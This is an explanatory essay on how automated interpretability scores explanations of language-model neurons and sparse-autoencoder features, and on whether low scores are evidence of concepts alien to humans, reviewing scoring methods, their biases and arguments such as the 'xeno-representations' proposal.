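# Are low automated explanation scores evidence of concepts alien to humans?

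## How are neurons and features explained and scored automatically?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the parts of another language model respond to. A large model has hundreds of thousands or millions of these parts, too many for people to inspect one by one, so researchers use models both to write the descriptions and to grade them. Each part gets a single number, the explanation score, which measures how well the description predicts what the part does. Many parts get low scores. One suggested reason is that some of them represent alien concepts, meaning distinctions that the model represents and uses but for which humans have no adequate concept. How far a low score can support that reading depends on how researchers compute it, which involves several steps that can't be seen in the final number.

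### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every neuron, a built-in unit of the network, has a numerical value called its activation. If a neuron's activation is zero on most tokens but jumps on a few, the neuron seems to detect something. The obvious way to identify it is to collect those few tokens and look for what they have in common.

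Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and such neurons are called polysemantic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) looked for the built-in dimension of a model's internal state that best tracks apostrophes. Apostrophes account for a large part of its strongest activations but very little of its middling and weak ones. A common hypothesis is that polysemanticity results from superposition, in which a network represents more distinctions than it has neurons by assigning each distinction to a direction (a particular combination of neurons) and letting the directions overlap. Any single neuron then takes part in many directions.

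A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the overlap. Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one token. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues trained, the autoencoder computes

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, the $\mathbf{f}_i$ are the rows of the learned matrix $M$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned offset. The rows form a dictionary of directions. Each entry of the dictionary is a feature (many papers write "latent"), and $c_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at that token. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$. The first term rewards a faithful reconstruction and the second pushes most of the $c_i$ to zero, so that a few features at a time have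 to do the work. Later designs enforce the sparsity in other ways, but the object that comes out is the same kind of thing.

A feature can be much more specific than a neuron in what it activates on. Cunningham and colleagues found one that activates on apostrophes and almost nothing else, and removing it from the model's internal state reduced the prediction of "s" as the next token more than any other prediction. It does not activate on every apostrophe, since other features activate on the ones in "we'll" and "don't". The scoring methods below treat neurons and features alike, and "unit" here means either.

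### The 2023 procedure

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that nearly all later work follows. Its procedure uses three models. The subject model is the one being studied, here GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The explainer reads examples of a neuron's activity and writes a description. The simulator reads the description and predicts the neuron's activity on other text. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. The OpenAI team released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL.

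Cunningham and colleagues applied the same procedure to features and wrote out their recipe with numbers, which makes it easy to follow:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of 50,000 lines of web text, run the subject model over them, and record the unit's activation at every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show 5 of them to the explainer, with the activation written beside each token, and ask for a short account of when the unit activates.
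3. Give the simulator that account and 10 fresh fragments without the activations: 5 more from the highly activating ones, and 5 random ones on which the unit shows at least some variation. The simulator predicts an activation for every token.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and real activations. That number is the simulation score.

In step 3, the simulator assigns a probability to each level from 0 to 10 for every token, and the prediction is the average level weighted by those probabilities. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the simulator because OpenAI's public interface did not return GPT-4's probabilities. GPT-3.5 is the weaker model, and a weaker simulator can lower a score even when the unit and the description stay the same.

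The correlation in step 4 is Pearson's. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out as OpenAI's code computes it, over all tokens of all the test texts pooled together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the real activation at token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the predicted activation, and bars mark averages over all tokens. The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, around 0 when the two are unrelated, and negative when the predictions tend to fall as the real activations rise.

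Suppose a text has five tokens and the unit's real activations are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2. Using the description, the simulator predicts 0, 0, 6, 0, 0. The real activations average 2 and the predictions average 1.2. Subtracting each average from its own values and multiplying the results token by token gives products that sum to 36. The squared deviations sum to 48 for the real activations and 28.8 for the predictions, and the square root of 48 × 28.8 is about 37.2. The score is the correlation between the real and predicted activations, 36 / 37.2, or about 0.97.

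| Predicted activations | Simulation score | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 | 0.97 | misses the weak activation |
| 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0.97 | the same, at half the strength |
| 0, 6, 6, 0, 0 | 0.53 | one false alarm |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0 | finds only the weak activation |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined | predicts no activity at all |

Missing the weak activation barely lowers the score, because the strong one dominates the sums. Halving all the predictions doesn't change the score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. But falsely predicting an activation on a single silent token cuts the score nearly in half, and a simulator that predicts the weak activation but misses the strong one scores exactly zero.

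Scores vary widely in practice. Among the first five features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, a description about the letter "W" and words starting with it scored 0.55, one about parts of people's names scored 0.33, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. OpenAI considered a description to account for most of a neuron's behavior on its top-activating texts if it scored at least 0.8, and only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored this high.

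### Why the test texts change the score

The method tests a description on a mix of top-activating and random text fragments, which is called top-and-random scoring. The alternative is to test on random text only. The two can give quite different scores for the same unit and description.

Random text is the better choice in principle, because it shows how the unit behaves in ordinary use. But most units are rarely active. If a feature activates on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 640 tokens (the size Cunningham and colleagues used) has only about a 6% chance of containing any activations. Even in texts chosen to include some activity, the activity will mostly be weak. If the worked example had no strong activation, the real values would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 2. The same description would then lead the simulator to predict all zeros, and the correlation would be undefined. Cunningham and colleagues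 therefore expect random-only scores to underestimate the true correlation when samples are small, and these scores were significantly lower than top-and-random scores on the same features.

Polysemantic units also score lower on random text because their strongest activations may all come from just one of the things they respond to, and the explainer sees only those activations. Random text includes the other things, which the description doesn't cover. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes on the 2023 work, presents top-and-random scoring partly as a way around this problem, because it tests the method as if polysemanticity were already solved.

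Top-and-random scoring has the opposite fault. It combines texts that activate the unit strongly with texts that barely activate it or don't activate it at all, so a simulator can raise its score just by telling the two kinds of text apart. For example, suppose we add a second text of five tokens, none of which activate the unit, to the five above. A simulator that predicts 5 for every token in the first text and 0 for every token in the second scores 0.42, even though it doesn't distinguish between the tokens in the first text.

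Chen gives the general form of this effect. The pooled correlation splits into a part earned within texts and a part earned between them:

$$r = r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat B)} + r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{B\hat B}$$

The first correlation, $r_{\text{within}}$, is computed after subtracting each text's average, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the averages. $B$ is the share of the real activations' variance that lies between texts, and $\hat B$ is the same share for the predictions. A predictor that uses only each text's average activation, with no information about its tokens, scores exactly $\sqrt{B}$. On a sample of 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, Chen found that such a predictor would score 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160 on the same texts. Even the rule "predict activity on the first five texts" scored 0.227, because OpenAI's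 files list the top-activating texts first. GPT-4 was not given that order, so it could not have used this rule. Given these baselines, a top-and-random score of, say, 0.2 is compatible with very little skill at locating the tokens that matter.

The mix of test texts also affects which faults in a description get noticed. EleutherAI, a research group that built an open-source version of the pipeline, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word *stop*" is too broad. It has high recall, meaning that it covers the texts that activate the feature, but low precision, meaning that it also covers many texts that do not. "The word *stop* after *don't*" is too narrow, with high precision but low recall. If most of the test texts containing "stop" are top-activating ones, the test has few or no texts on which the broad description could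 produce a false alarm, the error that lowered the score so much in the table above. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) argues that evaluations using only a neuron's top-activating inputs measure only recall. It proposes correlating the neuron's activations with the presence of the described concept, which also accounts for weak activations and false alarms.

### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator must produce a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions, which take less compute. They reasoned that because a sparse feature is mostly off, knowing whether it is on captures most of its variance. The model that answers these questions is called the scorer. The simulator is also a scorer, one that predicts token by token.

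In detection, the scorer reads the description and a few short texts, then picks out the texts that activate the unit. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature described as covering words for American football positions, especially the tight end. Given a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski, one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* and one about advertising rules, the scorer should pick only the first. Detection is a less strict test than simulation because the scorer does not have to locate the activation within the text.

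In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether those tokens activate the unit. For example, the scorer should answer yes when "tight end" is marked, but no when the marked word is "about" in a sentence about offensive line coaches, even though the topic is football. A description that captures the topic of the texts but not which tokens activate the unit can therefore pass detection and fail fuzzing.

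A usual way to score the answers is balanced accuracy, the average of two success rates:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{should be yes}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{should be no}]\big)$$

EleutherAI's early detection set-up used 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the unit's activation range, and 20 random texts that do not activate it. If the scorer accepts 40 of the 50 and rejects 15 of the 20, its rates are 0.80 and 0.75, and the score is their average, 0.775. A scorer that accepts every text has rates of 1 and 0, so it scores 0.5. The baseline is therefore 0.5 for detection and fuzzing but 0 for simulation, so a score of 0.5 indicates a useless description under detection or fuzzing and a fairly good one under simulation.

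The settings vary between projects. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a paper on writing descriptions in a structured language, uses 50 activating and 50 random texts of 32 tokens each, five to a prompt. Projects also create the wrong answers for fuzzing differently. Paulo and colleagues marked the wrong tokens in texts that activate the unit, whereas in the runs that Chen examined on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, the marks were in texts that do not activate it. Both tests are called fuzzing, but a description that captures only the topic could do well on the second and badly on the first.

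The metrics also don't agree closely on which descriptions are good. Paulo and colleagues compared the metrics' rankings across 600 features using Spearman correlation, where 1 means an identical ranking. The correlation was 0.70 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. Some of the disagreement may be noise, and some is surely because the metrics measure different things. Either way, further checks are needed before concluding that a description with a low simulation score would also score low on other metrics.

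### Ablation scoring

All the scores so far compare a prediction with the unit's activity. Bills and colleagues also defined a score that looks at what the activity does to the subject model's output. The idea is to overwrite the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and see how much the model's predictions for the next token change. If the description is good, the model should behave almost as before. The comparison case overwrites the neuron with its average activation, which throws away everything it had to contribute about the particular text. In symbols, as Atkinson and Feucht give it:

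$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n{=}s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x,\,n{=}\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the subject model's normal output on text $x$, a probability distribution over next tokens at each position. $m(x, n{=}s(x))$ is the output when the simulated activations $s(x)$ replace those of neuron $n$, and $m(x, n{=}\mu)$ is the output when the neuron's mean activation $\mu$ replaces them. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over token positions, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over texts. If the simulated activations disturb the output by 0.01 on average and the mean activation disturbs it by 0.04, the score is 1 − 0.01/0.04 = 0.75. A score of 0 means that the activations simulated from the description disturb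 the output as much as the mean activation does, and a negative score means that they disturb it more. If a neuron hardly affects the output, the denominator is close to zero and the score becomes very unstable.

Bills and colleagues regarded this as the better standard but found it expensive, so they used correlation as a reasonable stand-in. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that substitution. It tested GPT-4's descriptions from the OpenAI release by checking whether the neuron activates on all and only the texts that the description picks out, and whether changing the neuron changes how the model handles the concept. Even the descriptions with the highest claimed confidence had high error rates on the first test and showed little or no causal effect on the second. Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found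 features that make no sense from the texts that activate them but have an easily described effect on the output.

### What a score is a property of

An explanation score depends on the unit, the description, the explainer that wrote it, the scorer that used it, the test texts and the metric. Changing any one of these can change the score, so a score of 0.1 doesn't by itself show that a neuron is obscure.

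van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured some of these dependencies. They held the scorer fixed and varied the source of the texts, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the description, and then compared the resulting spread in scores with the spread between different designs of sparse autoencoder. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Some of the dependence on text source may be genuine, since a feature for program code has little to do on Wikipedia. The draw has no such excuse: it is an arbitrary choice by the experimenter. The scorer, which they did not vary, matters too, for EleutherAI found that its size affects the score of one and the same description.

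Paulo and colleagues wanted scores to identify three different problems: unfaithful descriptions, features that have no simple description, and sparse autoencoders that are poor overall. A low score can therefore have more than one cause, and a feature with no simple description could be a jumble of familiar concepts just as easily as one unfamiliar concept. Taken alone, a low score shows only that the description failed to predict the unit's activity on the texts tested.

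## Where are the scores low, and who has read this as a sign of alien concepts?

On May 9, 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large set of scores, for GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and raised the possibility that low scores point to alien concepts. The scores were low nearly everywhere, but lower in some parts of the network than in others. A good account of the low scores should also explain where they occur.

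### The 2023 record

OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that only about 0.3% of the neurons reached 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report that, under top-and-random scoring, neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 and 0.718 exceeded the scores of roughly 98.5% of neurons. OpenAI reached an average of 0.718 by searching for directions that are easy to describe instead of using the neurons themselves. Layer 10 is early among GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and scores fell with depth.

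Scores also fell as the subject model grew; Atkinson and Feucht say they "plummet". OpenAI suggested that this might be because larger models have more layers, and later layers may be harder to explain.

These results are from 2023, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores rose when OpenAI used larger explainer models, and again when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its descriptions. Neither change altered the neurons, so the low scores were at least partly due to poor descriptions.

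The pattern might still suggest alien concepts. Text enters the model as human words, so we would expect the early layers to stay close to them. Scores fell with depth and model size, as they should if deeper layers and larger models build distinctions of their own.

But Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that sparse autoencoder features in later layers of trained models also spread their activity over a wider range of tokens. A feature that depends on context takes a longer description than one that activates on a single word, which gives the explainer more chances to go wrong even if the concept is familiar.

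Late neurons may also relate more to the coming output than to the text so far. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. It could make the next word start with a capital letter, or it could count sentences. The 2023 method can't distinguish these functions because it describes a neuron only in terms of the input text.

Human brain recordings can also score low, which makes it less natural to read the fall in scores in later layers as a sign of alien concepts. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and others for explaining anything that turns text into a number. A language model writes a description, then writes new text to fit it. The score is how many standard deviations higher the unit's activity is on that text than on unrelated text. On BERT, an older language model, these scores fell in later layers, much as in GPT-2 XL. The researchers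 also applied the method to voxels, the small volumes of brain tissue in an fMRI scan, in people taking in language. The voxels scored much lower than BERT's early layers and about the same as its middle layers.

The low scores for voxels in the human brain could easily arise because each voxel pools the activity of many nerve cells and the scanner adds noise. Nobody would take these scores as evidence that human brains contain concepts that humans lack. Mixing and noise are also among the possible causes of low scores for neurons in a language model.

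### Size and depth in other studies

Two later sets of results don't fit the idea that models gain alien concepts as they get larger. If that idea were right, we would expect the units of larger models to be harder to understand, whatever the type of unit or test.

One study of vision models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), tested people instead of language models. It collected over 130,000 responses on 767 units in nine image-recognition models. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then had to say which of two new images activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

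This test doesn't use words, so a unit whose concept has no name could still pass if people can see what the images have in common. In one way, that makes it a fairer check for alien concepts than any score that depends on a written description.

People got about 80% right when the examples were real photographs. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to understand, across models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and training sets of 1 million to 400 million images. The most recent designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old at the time, but this decline was much smaller than the collapse in the GPT-2 study.

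The results for depth also differed. In seven of the nine models, a layer's position did not significantly predict how well people did. The other two were trained on 400 million images with CLIP, a method that teaches a model to match images with captions. In those two, people did better on later layers, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.64 between depth and the share of correct answers. Matching captions may make those layers respond to things that people can recognise, though Zimmermann and colleagues attribute the result more generally to training on large datasets.

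The 80% figure overstates how interpretable the units are, because the two test images came from the extreme ends of each unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply. (It dropped almost to chance when the example images were synthetic instead of photographs.) They checked whether the milder images might belong to a separate cluster of behavior, which would have made the harder test unfair, and found a single smooth distribution of activations. So people could recognise what a unit does at its strongest without understanding what it does most of the time.

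People failed even when no words were needed, which could lend some support to the idea of alien concepts. But Zimmermann and colleagues also compared the models' decisions with human decisions, and the models that behaved more like people did not have more understandable units. A network can apparently behave in a fairly human way with units that people can't interpret, so such units are weak evidence that the network as a whole categorizes things in an alien way.

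The other result concerns features from sparse autoencoders, which Heap and colleagues trained on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They took 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and score the descriptions. They measured fuzzing scores as the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one (0.5 is chance). Scores rose with model size, the opposite of what OpenAI found for neurons.

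This rise is not good evidence that larger models think in more human terms, because it also appeared when Heap and colleagues gave the models random weights, and such models have learned no concepts. Heap and colleagues guess that the dictionaries caused it. Each had 64 entries for every dimension of the model's internal state, so larger models got larger dictionaries, whose features may be more specific and therefore easier for the scorer to sort. If the choice of units can make scores rise with model size, it can also make them fall, so the 2023 trend is weak evidence by itself.

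In 2024, OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 and admitted that many of the resulting features were still hard to interpret and activated with no clear pattern, according to Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks*.

### OpenAI's remark

The idea that low scores might reflect alien concepts entered the discussion in half a sentence of OpenAI's list of limitations. OpenAI had asked for short descriptions, but noted that a neuron's behavior might be too complex to describe briefly. The neuron could be highly polysemantic, or it "could represent single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". OpenAI did not say which was more common, or claim to have found a neuron of the second kind.

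Jeff Wu, one of the researchers, told TechCrunch that most of the descriptions score quite poorly, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. Mobiinside, a Korean site that ran a version of the same article, includes two reasons, neither of which involves alien concepts: many neurons activate on five or six different things with no discernible pattern, and GPT-4, the explainer, sometimes misses a pattern that does exist.

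The press found the other possibility more interesting. The Independent's *ChatGPT creators try to use artificial intelligence to explain itself* put it in the subheading, which referred to a "chatbot" instead of GPT-2 and left out polysemantic neurons. Further down, the article quotes OpenAI's full sentence and suggests that nameless concepts may be part of the reason for the poor scores. This reporter's interpretation of a researcher's caveat is about as close as anyone in the 2023 discussion came to reading the scores as a sign of alien concepts.

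The neurons that the OpenAI team singled out by hand don't suggest alien concepts either. OpenAI wrote that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting and that GPT-4 couldn't explain many interesting ones. The paper's list of contributions credits team members with finding neurons for similes and a neuron for breaks in a pattern. These concepts are abstract, but any reader of English has them.

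OpenAI's phrase also fails to distinguish concepts that humans have no word for from concepts that they don't understand. *Could LLMs help generate new concepts in human language*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports many GPT-2 features that seemed coherent to the post's author, who couldn't find a word for them in any language they spoke. A missing word needn't lower an explanation score, since the explainer can write phrases. For example, Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but an English speaker can describe a feature for the lighter one as "light blue". Only a concept that people don't understand would be impossible to describe at any length, and features that seem coherent but have no name aren't evidence of such concepts.

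By 2024, OpenAI was describing the problem as one of mixed concepts. *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* says that the activity inside a language model is unpredictable and seems to represent many concepts at once, which was OpenAI's reason for moving from neurons to sparse autoencoders.

### Arguments that do not start from scores

Other authors have since argued that models have concepts that humans lack, but they don't infer this from low scores. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts. They propose inventing new words, some for human concepts that machines should learn and some for machine concepts that humans should learn. They assume that people can learn the machine concepts once they have words for them.

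*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, September 2026) is the fullest statement of the alien-concepts view so far, and no published reply seems to have appeared yet. Pierucci and colleagues claim that models may have concepts that are alien in the full sense, which they call xeno-representations. They distinguish these from several weaker things people mean by calling an AI alien: that it has superhuman abilities, that it has strange goals, or that it comes up with ideas humans were unlikely to think of but can follow once they hear them. They also exclude new combinations of old concepts, such as a mermaid, which anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand.

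They define it with three sets. $M$ contains all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses. $H$ contains the members of $M$ that people can adequately relate to concepts they have. Xeno-representations are whatever remains:

$$X = M \setminus H$$

Under this definition $X$ may be empty, because $M$ and $H$ would be the same set if people could interpret everything in the model. What belongs in $X$ also depends on the word "adequately", for which the paper gives no threshold. The paper describes an imagined feature that activates on a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture in which the apparent subject turns out to be background. The phrase "an expectation that is later revised" covers all five, but Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model's grouping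 might be more exact. Whether this feature belongs in $H$ or $X$ depends on how closely a description has to match it.

They also separate finding a representation from interpreting it. Without knowing what a direction stands for, researchers can label it, record when it is active, and measure what happens when they change it. This seems right, and it matters for low scores because a unit with no good description can still be worth studying.

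### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues argue by counting that there is room for xeno-representations. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of all internal states a model could be in at some point in its processing. A property of these states, such as "the model is representing Paris", picks out some of them, so Pierucci and colleagues treat every subset of $\mathcal{Z}$ as a property. The set of all properties is then the power set $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})$.

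Now take all possible descriptions, including ones in mathematics or computer code. Each is a finite string of symbols. One can list all strings of length one, then all of length two, and so on, so there are only countably many. Each string describes at most one property. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of properties that have a description, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is infinite, Cantor's theorem gives

$$|\mathcal{D}| \le |\mathbb{N}| < |\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Z})|$$

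and some properties therefore have no finite description.

The proof is valid, but it applies to anything with infinitely many possible states. The mercury in an idealised thermometer, for example, can stand at infinitely many heights, so by the same proof some sets of heights have no finite description. We learn nothing from this about what the thermometer represents. The proof doesn't depend on training, language or computation, so it can't be used to distinguish a language model from a thermometer or a human brain.

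Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that most subsets of $\mathcal{Z}$ are arbitrary and that the model never uses them, and they reserve "representation" for something that tracks a regularity across contexts and takes part in the model's computation. They present the counting argument as a result about *possible* distinctions, and they call it an empirical question whether trained models use any that fall outside human concepts.

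They also point out that real networks store numbers with finite precision. $\mathcal{Z}$ is then finite, with $N$ states and $2^N$ properties, and one could in principle describe any property by listing its states. Most properties still have no *short* description, even in tiny systems. Ten neurons that can each be on or off have 1,024 joint states and so $2^{1024}$ properties, or about $10^{308}$. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives fewer than $10^{148}$ strings of up to 100 characters, so almost none of these properties has a description that short. But almost all of them are random collections of states, and there is no reason to expect training to find them.

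There is a further difficulty, which seems more serious for anyone who wants to connect the argument to low scores. Every unit that anyone has scored has a finite description already. In the sparse autoencoder of Cunningham and colleagues, the states in which feature $i$ is active are

$$\{\mathbf{x} : \mathbf{f}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i > 0\}$$

and writing out the numbers in $\mathbf{f}_i$ and $b_i$ describes this set completely. Pierucci and colleagues' own example of a description, "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold $t$", has the same form. So every low-scoring feature lies inside $\mathcal{D}$, on the describable side of the gap. What it might lack is a description in terms of concepts that people have. That is a much narrower class than all finite strings, and counting strings can't tell us which features fall outside it.

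A second formal argument in the paper has a similar limit. Universal approximation theorems show that neural networks, under suitable conditions, can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, whether or not the function makes sense to people. So the architecture doesn't rule out xeno-representations, but whether a given model contains them depends on its training.

### Have researchers looked only for human concepts?

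The strongest argument concerns method. Pierucci and colleagues ask why, if the space of possible representations is so large, interpretability research keeps finding things like sentiment, refusal and geographical location. They compare this to Fermi's question about why we see no sign of other civilisations, and answer that researchers have mostly searched for what they could already name. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal state, needs examples that a person has labelled. Another standard method compares units with a fixed list of visual concepts. To find "persona vectors", researchers start from a written description of a character trait and look for the matching direction.

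The complaint is fair for these methods. Researchers who look for refusal and find it learn that the model represents refusal, but not what else it represents.

The concern about biased search applies less well to automated explanation. Bills and colleagues described and scored every neuron in GPT-2 XL without starting from a list of concepts. Their results are much closer to a census than a set of probes is, and they don't look especially familiar, since most neurons got a description that predicted them badly. Training a sparse autoencoder also requires no human labels. Pierucci and colleagues anticipate this point and argue that researchers still judge such methods by whether the features get coherent human-readable labels. That's true, but an automated pipeline would still record an alien feature, with a bad description and a low score, whereas a probe for sentiment would never find it.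 If researchers have scored any alien features, those features are probably already in the published data, among all the units that score badly for other reasons.

Still, researchers are more likely to write about a feature with a clear label, because it makes a better example. And a sparse autoencoder can only find the kinds of directions it is built to find, so it could miss a distinction spread across many layers. Both points weaken the objection that years of interpretability work have turned up only human concepts, but neither is evidence that models contain other concepts.

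### Training on human text

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and learning the distinctions people make in that text helps a model predict it. This is the main reason to expect that most of what a model represents will overlap with human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues accept this argument and add that later training on human instructions and preferences also encourages this overlap. But they argue that the overlap needn't be complete, because training also builds intermediate structures that help with prediction and need not correspond to any human concept.

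There is some direct evidence that model and human concepts overlap. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* identifies the neurons responsible for particular concepts, such as "cat", and compares their activity with human representations inferred from behavior. The two agreed about as closely as people agree with one another. But the study began with human concepts and looked for the neurons behind them, so it is open to the same complaint about method that Pierucci and colleagues make. It shows that models organise those concepts in a human way, but does not examine the rest of the model.

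The overlap argument is weaker for systems that learn from something other than human text. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments in which agents trained together on a shared task developed signals that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it once the reward depended only on the task. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that such training could also reshape the representations behind the signals, so that groups of models come to share distinctions that help them coordinate but have no human counterpart. This mechanism is plausible, but they present no case of it producing a xeno-representation, and they describe the examples in their catalogue as hypothetical.

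It also has little to do with the scores that started the discussion. GPT-2 XL learned to predict text from web pages and had no shared task to coordinate on. It is one of the language models less likely to have concepts that humans lack, yet nearly all of its neurons scored below 0.8.

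## When would a low score count as evidence of an alien concept?

It is hard to believe that almost every low-scoring neuron in GPT-2 XL represents something beyond human understanding. A low score is good evidence of an alien concept only if alien concepts produce low scores much more often than everything else does. Whether they do depends on what "alien" means, and people use the word in at least three senses.

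### Unnamed, unwieldy and ungraspable concepts

Unnamed concepts are ones that have no word but that people can learn from examples. Pierucci and colleagues note that English and Korean vocabularies divide up motion differently. A speaker of either language can learn the other's distinctions. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about giving models new words for concepts found in data, calls such concepts "alien", even though its method has the model describe each new word in English.

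Other distinctions are unwieldy, meaning that people could state them only at great length or in computer code. For example, no single sentence correctly classifies every case under a country's tax residency rules, but a patient reader can follow each clause of the rules. Pierucci and colleagues' catalogue of imagined xeno-representations includes a "syntactic braid", which tracks a joint relation between clause depth, token position, punctuation and text length. A formula could probably express this relation, although no grammatical term does.

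An ungraspable concept is one that no human could understand, however long the explanation. A review of the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* in *The New York Review of Books* compares us to a dog that can't understand calculus, and suggests that a more advanced physics might need concepts we can't grasp. According to *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness*, Nagel himself makes the weaker claim that future conceptions of the world might be ones we could not *now* understand. A physicist in 1700 could not have understood quantum mechanics, but students now learn it, so a concept that no one can understand yet is not necessarily ungraspable.

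*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "alien concepts" only for concepts that a machine has and that humans lack and could not learn, even with effort or a good explanation. Pierucci and colleagues use "xeno-representations" more broadly, since they hope that people will eventually understand some of them. The first entry in their catalogue is an "echoid", which makes distant words more likely to share some feature of spelling. They say people could describe it completely, so it seems not to fit their own definition.

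Whether a concept is merely unwieldy or impossible to grasp also depends on how much help people get. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations* allows them plenty of time, concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Someone with a notebook and a year to study might master a rule that nobody could hold in mind at once. The paper conjectures that models have few or no concepts that are both vital to their behavior and impossible for people to understand, but acknowledges that it offers no argument for this.

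### What a one-sentence description can test

An unnamed concept can score high if the explainer finds a phrase for it, but a good phrase is sometimes hard to find. A regular reader of an obscure blog may recognise the blogger's style at once but be unable to describe it well enough for a stranger to pick out the blogger's posts. A feature for that style could easily score low, even though people would grasp it from a few examples.

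An unwieldy concept is almost certain to score low, because a one-sentence explanation has to leave out most of the rule. A low score bears most directly on this meaning of "alien", because it suggests that there may be no short description that the explainer can find and the scorer can use. An ungraspable concept would also score low, so the score alone can't distinguish the two. To tell them apart, researchers would have to allow descriptions as long as a page or a program. If the score then rose, that would suggest an unwieldy concept. If it stayed low, the feature might be ungraspable, or it might not represent anything.

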